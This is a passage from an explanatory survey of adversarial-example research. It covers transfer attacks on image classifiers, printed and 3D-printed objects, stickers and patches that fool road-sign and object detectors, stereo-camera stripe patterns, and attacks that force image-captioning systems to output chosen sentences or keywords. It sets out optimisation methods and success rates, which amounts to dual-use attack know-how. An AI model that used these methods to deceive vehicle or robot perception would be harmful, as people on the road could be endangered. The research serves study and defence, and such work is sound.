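Better attacks have since reduced the protection that a different architecture gives. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests many of them under the same conditions. The attacks in the table below altered 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures to fool ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. The targets included vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn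 how the patches relate to each other. The figures are the shares of altered pictures that the targets mislabeled.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 49.2% | 32.8–54.6% | 11.9–19.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 17.7–36.5% | 7.5–15.7% |
| Iterative method with momentum | 99.9% | 37.4–57.9% | 14.5–28.1% |
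| OPS | 99.8% | 98.6–98.8% | 90.6–97.1% |

The basic iterative method is far stronger than the fast method against the network it attacks, but it transfers less well to other networks because its many steps fit the perturbation to that network's peculiarities. Adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each step, reduces this overfitting. OPS reduces it further by combining gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the picture. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones that had been left out of the original comparisons.

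These results cover untargeted attacks on networks that classify the same kind of pictures. They show that using a different architecture now gives little protection in that setting, but they do not measure the effect of different training data.

### Why do separately trained networks share weaknesses?

If all networks resembled one linear classifier, their input gradients should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost at right angles. This counts against the simple version of the linear account, but the gradients could still share a weak common component, since the effect of even a slight similarity in direction can add up over 150,000 pixel values.

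The decision boundaries matched much better. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and changed it in two directions, along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. The region where the fish was still recognised had nearly the same outline for all five networks. VGG-16's region also had a small hole close to the original photograph, where only VGG-16 gave a wrong label. An attack that stops in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which may be why very small changes transfer so poorly.

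Further out, different networks gave different wrong labels, and no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere on the plane. So a step along one gradient is unlikely to reach a chosen label on any network, let alone on several.

Networks can share decision boundaries even when their internal values differ. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* with two networks that compute the same function from different internal values. For example, one network might have internal values (a, b) and weights (3, −1), while the other has values (b, a) and weights (−1, 3). Both give a score of 3a − b, so any change to the image affects their scores equally. But adding 1 to the first internal value in each network raises the first network's score by 3 and lowers the second's by 1.

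To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting values. Perturbations of the image fooled the other networks almost as well as the ones they were made for, even when the attack aimed for a chosen label. Perturbations added directly to the internal values seldom transferred. Some did in the first layer, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Attacking more networks at once made no clear difference to transfer, unlike in Liu's experiments, possibly because these networks were already so alike. The argument explains why networks with similar functions share adversarial examples, but not why training gives them such similar functions.

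Adversarial training changes which networks share weaknesses. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a maxout network trained on adversarial digits misread only 19.6 per cent of the adversarial digits made for an ordinary network, while those made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9 per cent of the time. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared many pairs of classifiers and found that adversarially trained ones are sensitive to similar changes, even when their architectures differ. It found almost no such similarity in pairs that included an ordinary classifier. Among the adversarially trained classifiers, a plain iterative attack transferred about as well as OPS. An attacker who knows that a hidden model was adversarially trained may therefore do best with an adversarially trained surrogate.

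## Do the attacks work on real objects, and would a real attacker use them?

The attacks described so far change the numbers in an image file. A car or a robot takes its own pictures, so an attacker has to change the object in front of the camera. The printer, the light and the lens then alter the pixel values. From 2016 on, researchers argued over whether adversarial examples would still work after these changes, and whether anyone outside a laboratory would bother to make them.

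### Printed and photographed

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first systematic test. They printed ordinary and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone pointed roughly straight at the page. Software then used QR codes in the corners to crop out the pictures, and Inception v3 classified them. They tried each combination of method and ε on 102 random pictures.

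They measured the destruction rate. Of the pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, this is the share that it classified correctly again in the photograph.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

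The least-likely-class attack reduced accuracy the most on digital images but the least on photographs of printed ones. At 16 levels, the network classified only 1 per cent of that attack's images correctly before printing but 60 per cent in the photographs, compared with 71 per cent for photographs of unaltered pictures. For the fast method, accuracy was 36 per cent both before and after, compared with 80 per cent for photographs of unaltered pictures.

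Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on finely matched pixel values, which a printer and a camera easily disturb. For example, if an attack raises one pixel by 16 levels and lowers its neighbour by 16, a blur that averages the two removes the change, but it would preserve the change if both pixels had risen by 16. In a separate test on 1,000 digital images, changes of brightness and contrast undid less than 5 per cent of the fast and basic iterative examples, and less than 20 per cent of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90 per cent of the iterative ones.

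Using only pictures that the network had got wrong with at least 80 per cent confidence helped the fast method but, unexpectedly, hurt the basic iterative method. At 16 levels, the destruction rate fell to 5.1 per cent for the fast method and rose to 60 per cent for the iterative one. The iterative method's extra confidence apparently came from details that did not survive printing.

None of these attacks took the printer or camera into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six pictures and found that the usual one-step and iterative attacks, limited to changes of 2 to 16 levels, failed after printing. The same attacks often reduced accuracy to zero when they computed the loss from the model's answers to photographs of the printouts.

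### Distance and angle

Pointing a phone camera at a sheet of paper is a mild test of an attack. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car's camera views a road sign from many distances and angles, and that a perturbation made for one view would fail in most others.

They printed stop signs on A4 paper, some of them altered to fool YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs but only 29 per cent of those altered with the iterative method. At a metre and a half, it found 28 and 27 per cent, so the attack no longer worked. But signs altered with the fast method to fool a separate classifier had coarser patterns, and YOLO found only 7 per cent of them at the longer distance, compared with 30 per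 cent of the unaltered signs.

Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made mistakes. It mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in all the others, so a car that took a majority vote over the frames would have ignored the error. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone could build one that works under most viewing conditions.

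Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by putting the viewing conditions into the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image x′ that solves

maximise E over t ~ T of [log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

x is the original and t is one way of seeing it, for example rotated by 20 degrees in dim light. T is the probability distribution over such transformations, and E is the average over that distribution. The distance d measures how different the two versions look after the transformation, in a colour scale that roughly follows human vision, and λ sets the penalty for that difference.

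Averaging over views changes which perturbation is best. Suppose one perturbation gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.0001 from the side, and another gives it 0.6 from both. An attack that uses only the front view selects the first. The new method selects the second, because its average log-probability is −0.5, compared with −4.6 for the first.

The program cannot compute the average exactly, so at every step it draws a batch of random transformations and follows their average gradient. For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on the surface and t renders the object in a random pose. Each pixel of the resulting image is a weighted sum of points on the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also varied the lighting, camera noise and the 3D printer's colour errors.

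They printed a turtle that Inception v3 was meant to label "rifle" and a baseball that it was meant to label "espresso", with both targets chosen at random. In 100 photographs of each, taken from many sides, the results were:

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Even the misses were often close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

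This answers Lu and colleagues' question about angles better than their question about distance. The optimisation allowed any rotation but varied the camera distance by only a fifth, from 2.5 to 3 units, whereas a car's camera may first detect a sign from tens of metres away. The perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range. Some of the altered objects looked the same as the originals, and others had visible marks.

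### Stickers and patches

Road signs were the subject of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They used a similar average, but partly over real photographs of signs from different distances and angles:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + N + E over photographs xᵢ of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), target)

The mask M confines the perturbation δ to chosen parts of the sign, since an attacker cannot repaint the background. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to fit each photograph, and N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To decide where the stickers should go, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the attack on the whole sign with a penalty that favours few changes, saw where those changes clustered, and put the mask there.

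They tested the signs from up to 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away, then from a car driving at up to 20 miles per hour. The table gives the share of pictures that received the target label.

| Object | Change | Target label | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, US classifier | Poster over the whole sign | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, US classifier | Black and white stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
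| Stop sign, US classifier | Stickers resembling graffiti | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stop sign, German classifier | Black and white stickers | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Microwave, Inception v3 | One sticker | Phone | 90% | not reported |
| Coffee mug, Inception v3 | One sticker | Cash machine | 71.4% | not reported |

The researchers used their own two road-sign classifiers and had full access to both. They also cut the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. With rougher, partly random cropping, the stickers produced the target label in 70 per cent of cases on the US classifier and 60 per cent on the German one.

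Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected to the cropping. A close crop, scaled to a standard size, removes most of the differences in distance and angle that the attack was supposed to withstand. They ran the published pictures and videos through two ordinary detectors, which have to locate the sign themselves, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that there was no evidence that a physical object could fool a detector. Two months later, three of the four researchers reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) that they had made signs that fooled the same two detectors, although the changes had to be large.

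Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to disguise an object as something else and made a sticker to put next to it. Their optimisation averages over scenes x and positions l as well as over rotations and sizes t of the patch p:

maximise E over x, t, l of [log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))]

The function A pastes the patch into the scene. Because the average covers many scenes, the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in view. VGG16 labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When the researchers put a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. In digital tests, the patches worked much better than same-sized pictures of a real toaster.

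Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. They made the patch with access to VGG16 and four other networks. It had some effect on a phone app they had no access to, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

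All these stickers are easy to see. Eykholt and colleagues call theirs "visible, but inconspicuous", because people are used to graffiti on road signs, and Brown and colleagues suggest that passers-by might mistake a patch for art. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes two drawbacks of such attacks, the visible marks and the need to tamper with every object, and uses a dotted sticker on the camera instead.

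### Does the change have to be invisible?

If visible stickers work, an attacker has little reason to hide the change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticised the whole field on this point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Most papers on defences assumed that an attacker receives a random picture and may make only a change with a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face that limit, and found none.

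They found many attackers with looser limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want to watch the match and will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border. A spammer can create an image from scratch. A person whose face is on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that a guard would accept as a real face.

Researchers' favourite example was the stop sign, which Gilmer and colleagues thought a poor choice. An attacker who wants cars to miss a sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues grant that people may take longer to notice a subtler attack and that the attacker can more easily deny it, but an attacker who can't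 make the change invisible will usually still go ahead.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This attack is easier against a defence that withstands small perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented within the paper, arguing that how easily an attacker can find a model's errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models matters more than how many errors the model makes. Errors found with one gradient step make up a tiny share of all possible images, but an attacker can find them almost whenever they want. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection depends on how often attackers appear. For one classifier trained to resist small perturbations, the training was worthwhile only if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs came from an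 attacker using such perturbations.

Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) stated the practical objection in their title, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with people from industry and could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack in the real world. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that they consider simple, blind changes the most practical attack on systems that watch networks for intruders, because these changes require no knowledge of the model.

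That is evidence only about known attackers, and a successful attacker has no reason to publish their method. An attacker also doesn't need gradients to exploit the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone could try random changes, keep the best and repeat. The one-pixel attack already worked this way.

### A test of reliability

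Small perturbations are worth studying even if no criminal ever uses them, because they let a program test a model on new pictures without the labeling that new pictures normally require. A picture of a panda still shows a panda if no pixel value changes by more than two levels, so the program can alter it in any number of ways and check the model's answer each time. If the answer changes, the model has made a mistake, whether or not an attacker caused the change.

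Gilmer and colleagues accept this. They write that errors found by optimisation are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible", and suggest that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than security. Goodfellow adds that this basic research may later help security too.

Passing this test, however, shows only that a model withstands one kind of change, even though failing it shows that the model is unreliable. Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST classifier that at the time best resisted small L-infinity changes, and altered only the empty background around the digits, by as much as they liked. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier got all of them wrong. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also made it misclassify the digit, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of the model. Goodfellow and his colleagues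 had introduced the norm limits in 2014 as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 it had not.

### Commercial cars

The early road-sign attacks targeted models that researchers had built or downloaded. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. The first broad test was *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. All three attacks, including the one by Eykholt's group, hide a sign from a detector.

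They made the stickers using two public detectors, without access to the cars' software, and drove at 5 miles per hour towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They tested each combination of three attacks, two detectors and five pairs of car and sign three times, for 30 combinations in all. The car missed the sign every time in two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, and recognised it every time in the other 28. The attacks' success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

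Wang and colleagues found one possible reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign only has to work for one moment.

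If a car remembers every sign it recognises, hiding a sign is much harder than faking one, because hiding has to work every time the car looks and faking has to work only once. Suppose the car gets n independent chances to recognise a sign, and the attack works each time with probability p. Hiding the sign then succeeds with probability pⁿ, and faking one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten chances, an attack that works 90 per cent of the time hides a sign in only 35 per cent of drives, while one that works 10 per cent of the time produces a false sign in 65 per cent. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50 to 90 per cent or so to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

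Memory doesn't explain the road tests very well, though. The one car without it recognised the stop sign in all six combinations, and the car that the attacks fooled did have it. Poor transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own software is at least as likely a cause. The study also provides little evidence about attackers who have that software, or about fake signs, which it did not test on the cars.

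### Stripes and distance

Some physical attacks need neither gradients nor a hidden pattern. Many robots and some vehicles judge distance with two cameras side by side. An object appears in slightly different places in the two pictures, and the closer it is, the larger the shift. With f for the focal length in pixels, B for the distance between the cameras and s for the shift in pixels,

depth = f × B / s

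If f is 1,000 and B is 0.2 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. To find the shift, the system matches points between the two pictures. On a fence whose stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 25 or 15 pixels matches just as well as 20, so the system may calculate that the fence is 8 or 13 metres away.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's group, working with two Japanese universities, exploited this ambiguity. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The weakness appeared in every type of sensor, conventional algorithm and AI model they tested.

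A pattern can work without covering the whole scene, but a small one needs some design. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that just repeating a motif inside a patch had almost no effect. A system estimated that the patch was 7.1 metres away when it was 7 metres away. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) built patches from repeated blocks, dense gaps and sharp edges, without adjusting individual pixels, and photographed them from a small ground vehicle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) optimised a printed texture that covers an object and makes the object merge with the background in the depth map, so that a driving system overlooks it.

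Rampazzi stresses that ordinary surroundings can cause the same error without an attacker, which makes it a safety problem as well as a security one. For conventional algorithms, the Florida group wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns, and tested their approach in simulation and on a real vehicle.

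## Can a captioning system be made to say a chosen sentence?

An attacker who wants a particular label has to raise one class score above the others. A captioning system chooses its words one at a time, so an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to make the intended word score highest about ten times in a row, with a single change to the picture. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced an attack that does this, which they called Show-and-Fool after the captioning system it targeted, Show and Tell. They describe it as the first work on adversarial examples for image captioning, although another group had already attacked a system that captions separate regions of a picture.

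### Why a sentence is harder to force than a label

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 possible answers, whereas a captioning system with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could output any of 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences. If an attacker treated every sentence as a class, there would be far more classes than training images, and many classes would mean the same thing, such as "a dog on a beach" and "a dog standing on the sand".

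The words also depend on one another, so one wrong word can change the rest of the sentence. Even if the words were independent, an attack that got each one right 95 per cent of the time would get all ten words of a ten-word sentence right only about 60 per cent of the time.

Captioners write far fewer sentences than they could. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80 per cent of their system's captions appeared word for word in the training data. When they cut the beam search from 20 partial sentences to 3, the figure was still 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a captioner that never saw a passive sentence in training cannot write one, however the attacker changes the picture. To avoid impossible targets, they used the system's own captions for other photographs. Their results therefore show how well an attacker can choose among sentences the system already writes.

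### A margin for every word

Show-and-Fool solves the same kind of problem as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack:

minimise c · loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖₂², subject to I + δ ∈ [−1, 1]ⁿ

Here I is the image, δ is the perturbation and n is the number of pixel values. Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution keeps those values between −1 and 1. The constant c starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by ten until the attack succeeds. It then tries values between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

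For a target sentence S, the loss has one term for each word position t:

loss = Σₜ max(−ε, highest logit of any other word at t − logit of Sₜ at t)

Suppose the target is "a brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed", and the logits at the third position are 6 for "dog", 3.5 for "teddy" and 2 for "horse". With ε = 1, the value Chen and colleagues mostly used, this position adds 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 to the loss. If the attack raises "teddy" to 5.5 and lowers "dog" to 5, the term falls to −0.5. "Teddy" now has the highest logit, but widening its lead would still lower the loss. Once "teddy" reaches 6.2, the difference is −1.2 and the term stays at −1, so the optimiser works on positions where the target word is still behind.

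The program computes the logits at each position by feeding the decoder the earlier words of the target, even if the system would have written different ones. The attack can therefore work on all the words at once. If every term is negative, a captioner that always picks the most likely next word will write the target.

A captioner that uses beam search might not produce the target sentence even if each target word is the most likely one at its position. Suppose the target begins with "a", which has a probability of 0.5, and its next word has a probability of 0.3. If "two" has a probability of 0.4 at the start and "dogs" then has 0.9, the rival beginning has a joint probability of 0.36, compared with 0.15 for the target. The printed formula also leaves out the end-of-sentence marker, so it doesn't reward stopping in the right place.

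Chen and colleagues tried a second loss that has neither gap, namely minus the log-probability of the whole target sentence, including the end marker.

### From a stop sign to a teddy bear

The attacks targeted the released version of Show and Tell, which uses Inception v3 as its encoder. The test images were 1,000 random photographs from the MSCOCO validation set. An attack succeeded only if the caption matched the target exactly. One thousand optimisation steps took about 38 seconds per picture.

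The attack succeeded for 95.8 per cent of the pictures. In one example, the system first described a photograph as "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road." After the attack, the photograph looked the same, but the caption was "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." The system's second and third choices also described a large or brown teddy bear on a bed.

The successful perturbations had an average L2 norm of 2.213. Inception v3 takes in 268,203 values, so the root-mean-square change per value was 2.213/√268,203 = 0.0043. Pixel values here run from −1 to 1, so this is about 0.54 levels on the 0–255 scale. Carlini and Wagner needed a perturbation of about the same size to make Inception v3 give a randomly chosen label.

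An ordinary image file stores only whole-number levels, and Chen and colleagues do not report whether the captions stayed the same after rounding. If the changes follow a bell curve, nearly two thirds of them are smaller than half a level, and rounding would erase them wherever the original value was a whole number. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, found that rounding can stop a perturbation from fooling a classifier, and devised a way of rounding that keeps it effective. The program that Chen and colleagues published saves each altered picture, but its instructions do not include captioning the saved file again. The 95.8 per cent rate is therefore evidence about numbers fed straight into the network, and the rate for saved files may be lower.

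The attack failed in 4.2 per cent of cases, but the captions in those cases still shared many words with the target. For the best values of c, the system's top five captions had an average BLEU score of about 0.4 when compared with the target.

### Choosing only the keywords

An attacker may care only that a caption mentions certain things. For this case, Chen and colleagues let the attacker name one to three keywords, which may appear anywhere in the sentence. The loss becomes

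loss = Σⱼ minₜ max(−ε, highest logit of any other word at t − logit of Kⱼ at t)

The sum runs over the keywords Kⱼ. For each one, the minimum selects the position where the keyword is closest to being the top-scoring word, and the optimiser works on that position.

The attack now has no target sentence to feed to the decoder, so it starts with the picture's original caption. After every five steps, it captions the altered picture and feeds in the new caption instead, so the sentence can change around the keywords.

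Two keywords may compete for the same position. Suppose the keywords are "dog" and "cat", and the logits at the second position are 6 for "dog", 5.9 for "cat" and 3 for "man". At the fifth position, the logits are 6 for "table" and 2 for "cat". The term for "dog" is 5.9 − 6 = −0.1, and the term for "cat" is the smaller of 6 − 5.9 = 0.1 and 6 − 2 = 4. The total is zero, which looks like near success even though only one of the two words can fill the second position.

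Chen and colleagues solved this with a gate that replaces a keyword's term with a very large number at any position where another keyword already has the highest logit. In the example, the gate rules out the second position for "cat". The smallest remaining term for "cat" is the 4 at the fifth position, so the optimiser starts raising the logit of "cat" there.

The targets were nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the system's captions for other photographs.

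| Target | Success, margin loss | Average L2 | Success, log-probability loss | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |

An attack using the target keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" made the system caption a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee." When the attack failed to get all three keywords into a caption, the caption often contained one or two of them.

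Chen and colleagues had expected keywords to be easier in one way, because many sentences could contain them, and harder in another, because the caption still had to make sense. Forcing two or three keywords into a caption took a slightly larger change to the image than forcing a whole sentence. This is probably because a complete target is a sentence the captioner is known to produce, while with keywords the optimiser has to find one.

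The log-probability loss needed smaller changes to the image than the logit loss in every row of the table. Chen and colleagues still recommend the logit loss because softmax gradients can vanish. That objection is weaker for log-probabilities than for raw probabilities, as it was with Carlini and Wagner's losses.

### Is it enough to fool the encoder?

If a captioner describes whatever its encoder recognises, an attacker could change the caption by making the encoder misclassify the picture. Chen and colleagues tested this with 800 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack and the iterative gradient sign method to make the classifier assign each photograph a random wrong label, and both attacks succeeded every time. They then gave the altered photographs to the captioning system Show and Tell.

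A caption counted as a success if it contained any word from the new label, or from up to five levels of broader categories above it. For the label "broccoli", the words "vegetable" and "food" would also count. Even so, the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded in only 22.4 per cent of cases, and those from the iterative method in 34.5 per cent. The average L2 norms of their perturbations were 2.87 and 15.6, both larger than Show-and-Fool needed for a complete sentence.

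The decoder receives the 2,048 numbers whose weighted sums determine the classifier's label, but not the label itself. An attack can shift those sums towards "broccoli" without making the 2,048 numbers resemble those of a real broccoli photograph. The altered images may also have transferred poorly, because Show and Tell's copy of Inception v3 had been trained further on MSCOCO. If Chen and colleagues made the images on the standard ImageNet classifier, they were attacking slightly different weights from those in Show and Tell.

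The control therefore shows that changing the label is not enough, but an attacker may still not need the decoder. Sabour's group had already made one photograph produce nearly the same internal values as another. In *Mimic and Fool*, Chaturvedi and Garain (2019) applied that idea to captioners. They adjusted a blank image until the encoder's output resembled that of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise, yet Show and Tell gave it the same caption as the photograph in 74 per cent of 1,000 cases. The figure was 81 per cent for Show, Attend and Tell, whose decoder draws on different parts of the picture for each word.

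Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, did the same with small changes to ordinary photographs. They trained a generator network to produce a perturbation that brings the encoder's internal values for one picture close to those for a target picture. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but nothing from the decoder, and many captioners use encoders that anyone can download.

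Show and Tell gave the altered picture exactly the target picture's caption in 31.9 to 64.1 per cent of cases, depending on how large a change was allowed. At the highest rate, the average L2 norm of the change was 6.56, about three times Show-and-Fool's. For Show, Attend and Tell, the rates were 39.3 to 66.7 per cent. Aafaq and colleagues quote 66.7 per cent for Show and Tell when they compare their method with the control experiment, but their detailed results give that figure for Show, Attend and Tell. The comparison still favours their method with the correct figure, because they required an exact sentence while the control required only one related word.

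They also counted looser matches, with a METEOR score above 0.15, and reached 90.1 per cent on Show and Tell. That threshold is low enough that "a dog that is laying down on ground" just passed for a target that described a black and white dog next to a bottle.

### Fixing words at chosen places

Show-and-Fool can make a captioning system produce a complete chosen sentence, or include a few chosen words in any position. In 2019, *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, covered the cases in between, where the attacker fixes the words at some positions and leaves the others free, as in "A cat sitting on ___ chair ___ a ___".

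The probability of such a partial caption is the sum over all the ways of filling the gaps:

P(fixed words | δ) = Σ P(fixed words and gap words | δ)

Suppose the attacker wants a caption that starts with "a" and has "dog" as its third word, with any word between them. The captioner might write "a brown" with probability 0.3 and follow it with "dog" with probability 0.5, or write "a small" with probability 0.2 and follow it with "dog" with probability 0.4. Together, these two captions contribute 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23 to the total probability, and every other word that could fill the gap adds a little more. With three gaps and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the sum has 10¹² terms.

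Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. One, the generalised expectation-maximisation (GEM) algorithm, alternates between estimating which words are likely to fill each gap in the caption, given the current picture, and altering the picture. Each alteration aims to raise the log-probability of the partial caption, averaged over those fillings, with a penalty of λ‖δ‖₂² on the size of the change. To keep the computation manageable, the algorithm considers only the three most likely words for each gap.

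The other algorithm is a structural support vector machine, a method that compares complete outputs instead of single labels. It fills the gaps with the likeliest words to get one complete target sentence. Then it looks for the strongest rival, a sentence with a high probability and different words in the fixed places, and alters the picture to

minimise λ‖δ‖₂² + log P(rival) − log P(target)

It repeats both steps, since the best filling and the strongest rival change as the picture changes.

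Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs with five target sentences each, again taken from the attacked system's captions for other pictures. They tested Show, Attend and Tell, Show and Tell, and a third system trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of attacks that put every fixed word in its place.

| Fixed words | Show, Attend and Tell: GEM | Show, Attend and Tell: structural SVM | Show and Tell: GEM | Show and Tell: structural SVM |
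|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 99.3% | 98.1% | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| All but one | 91.5% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| All but two | 75.9% | 84.7% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| All but three | 56.0% | 75.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |
| One | 89.1% | 85.0% | 46.1% | 28.7% |
| Three | 89.2% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 22.7% |

Freeing some of the words lowered the success rate on Show, Attend and Tell. It should have made the attacker's task easier, because any picture that produces the whole target sentence also produces the right words in all the fixed places. The lower rates therefore come from the attack algorithms and don't show that the captioner resists partial captions better. Xu and colleagues explain that a free word adds uncertainty, which affects every word after it. The attacker's simplest remedy is to target a full sentence that contains the desired words, provided the captioner can produce it. This would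 probably have helped with Show-and-Fool's keywords too.

The gap between the two captioners is larger, and Xu and colleagues trace it to how the picture reaches the decoder. Show, Attend and Tell feeds in image features at every step, so the gradient for each word has a short path back to the pixels. Show and Tell feeds them in only once, before the first word, so the gradient for the eighth word travels back through all the earlier steps and its influence on the picture weakens. In line with this, the success rate on Show and Tell fell with each successive word position. The encoder was not the main cause, since success rates for whole sentences dropped further, to 34 and 37 per cent, when Xu and colleagues gave Show and Tell the same type of encoder as Show, Attend and Tell.

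Aafaq and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because their attack sends no gradients through the decoder and did nearly as well on Show and Tell as on the other system. But the design cannot be the whole reason, because Show-and-Fool made a Show and Tell system produce the exact target sentence 95.8 per cent of the time.

### Why did Show-and-Fool do worse in a second test?

Xu and colleagues also reran Show-and-Fool, and its success rate dropped to between 52 and 66 per cent. They raised two objections to its mathematics.

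One concerns a step in the derivation. The log-probability of a word is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum over all words:

log P(word) = z(word) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A word's log-probability is its logit minus a term that depends on every logit. Chen and colleagues treat that term as a constant and conclude that it is enough to maximise the target's logits. But a change to the picture changes all the logits, and so changes the term. Suppose there are only two words, and the target has a logit of 3 and its rival 4. The target's probability is 0.27. If an attack raises the logits to 5 and 8, the target's probability drops to 0.05, even though its logit has risen by 2.

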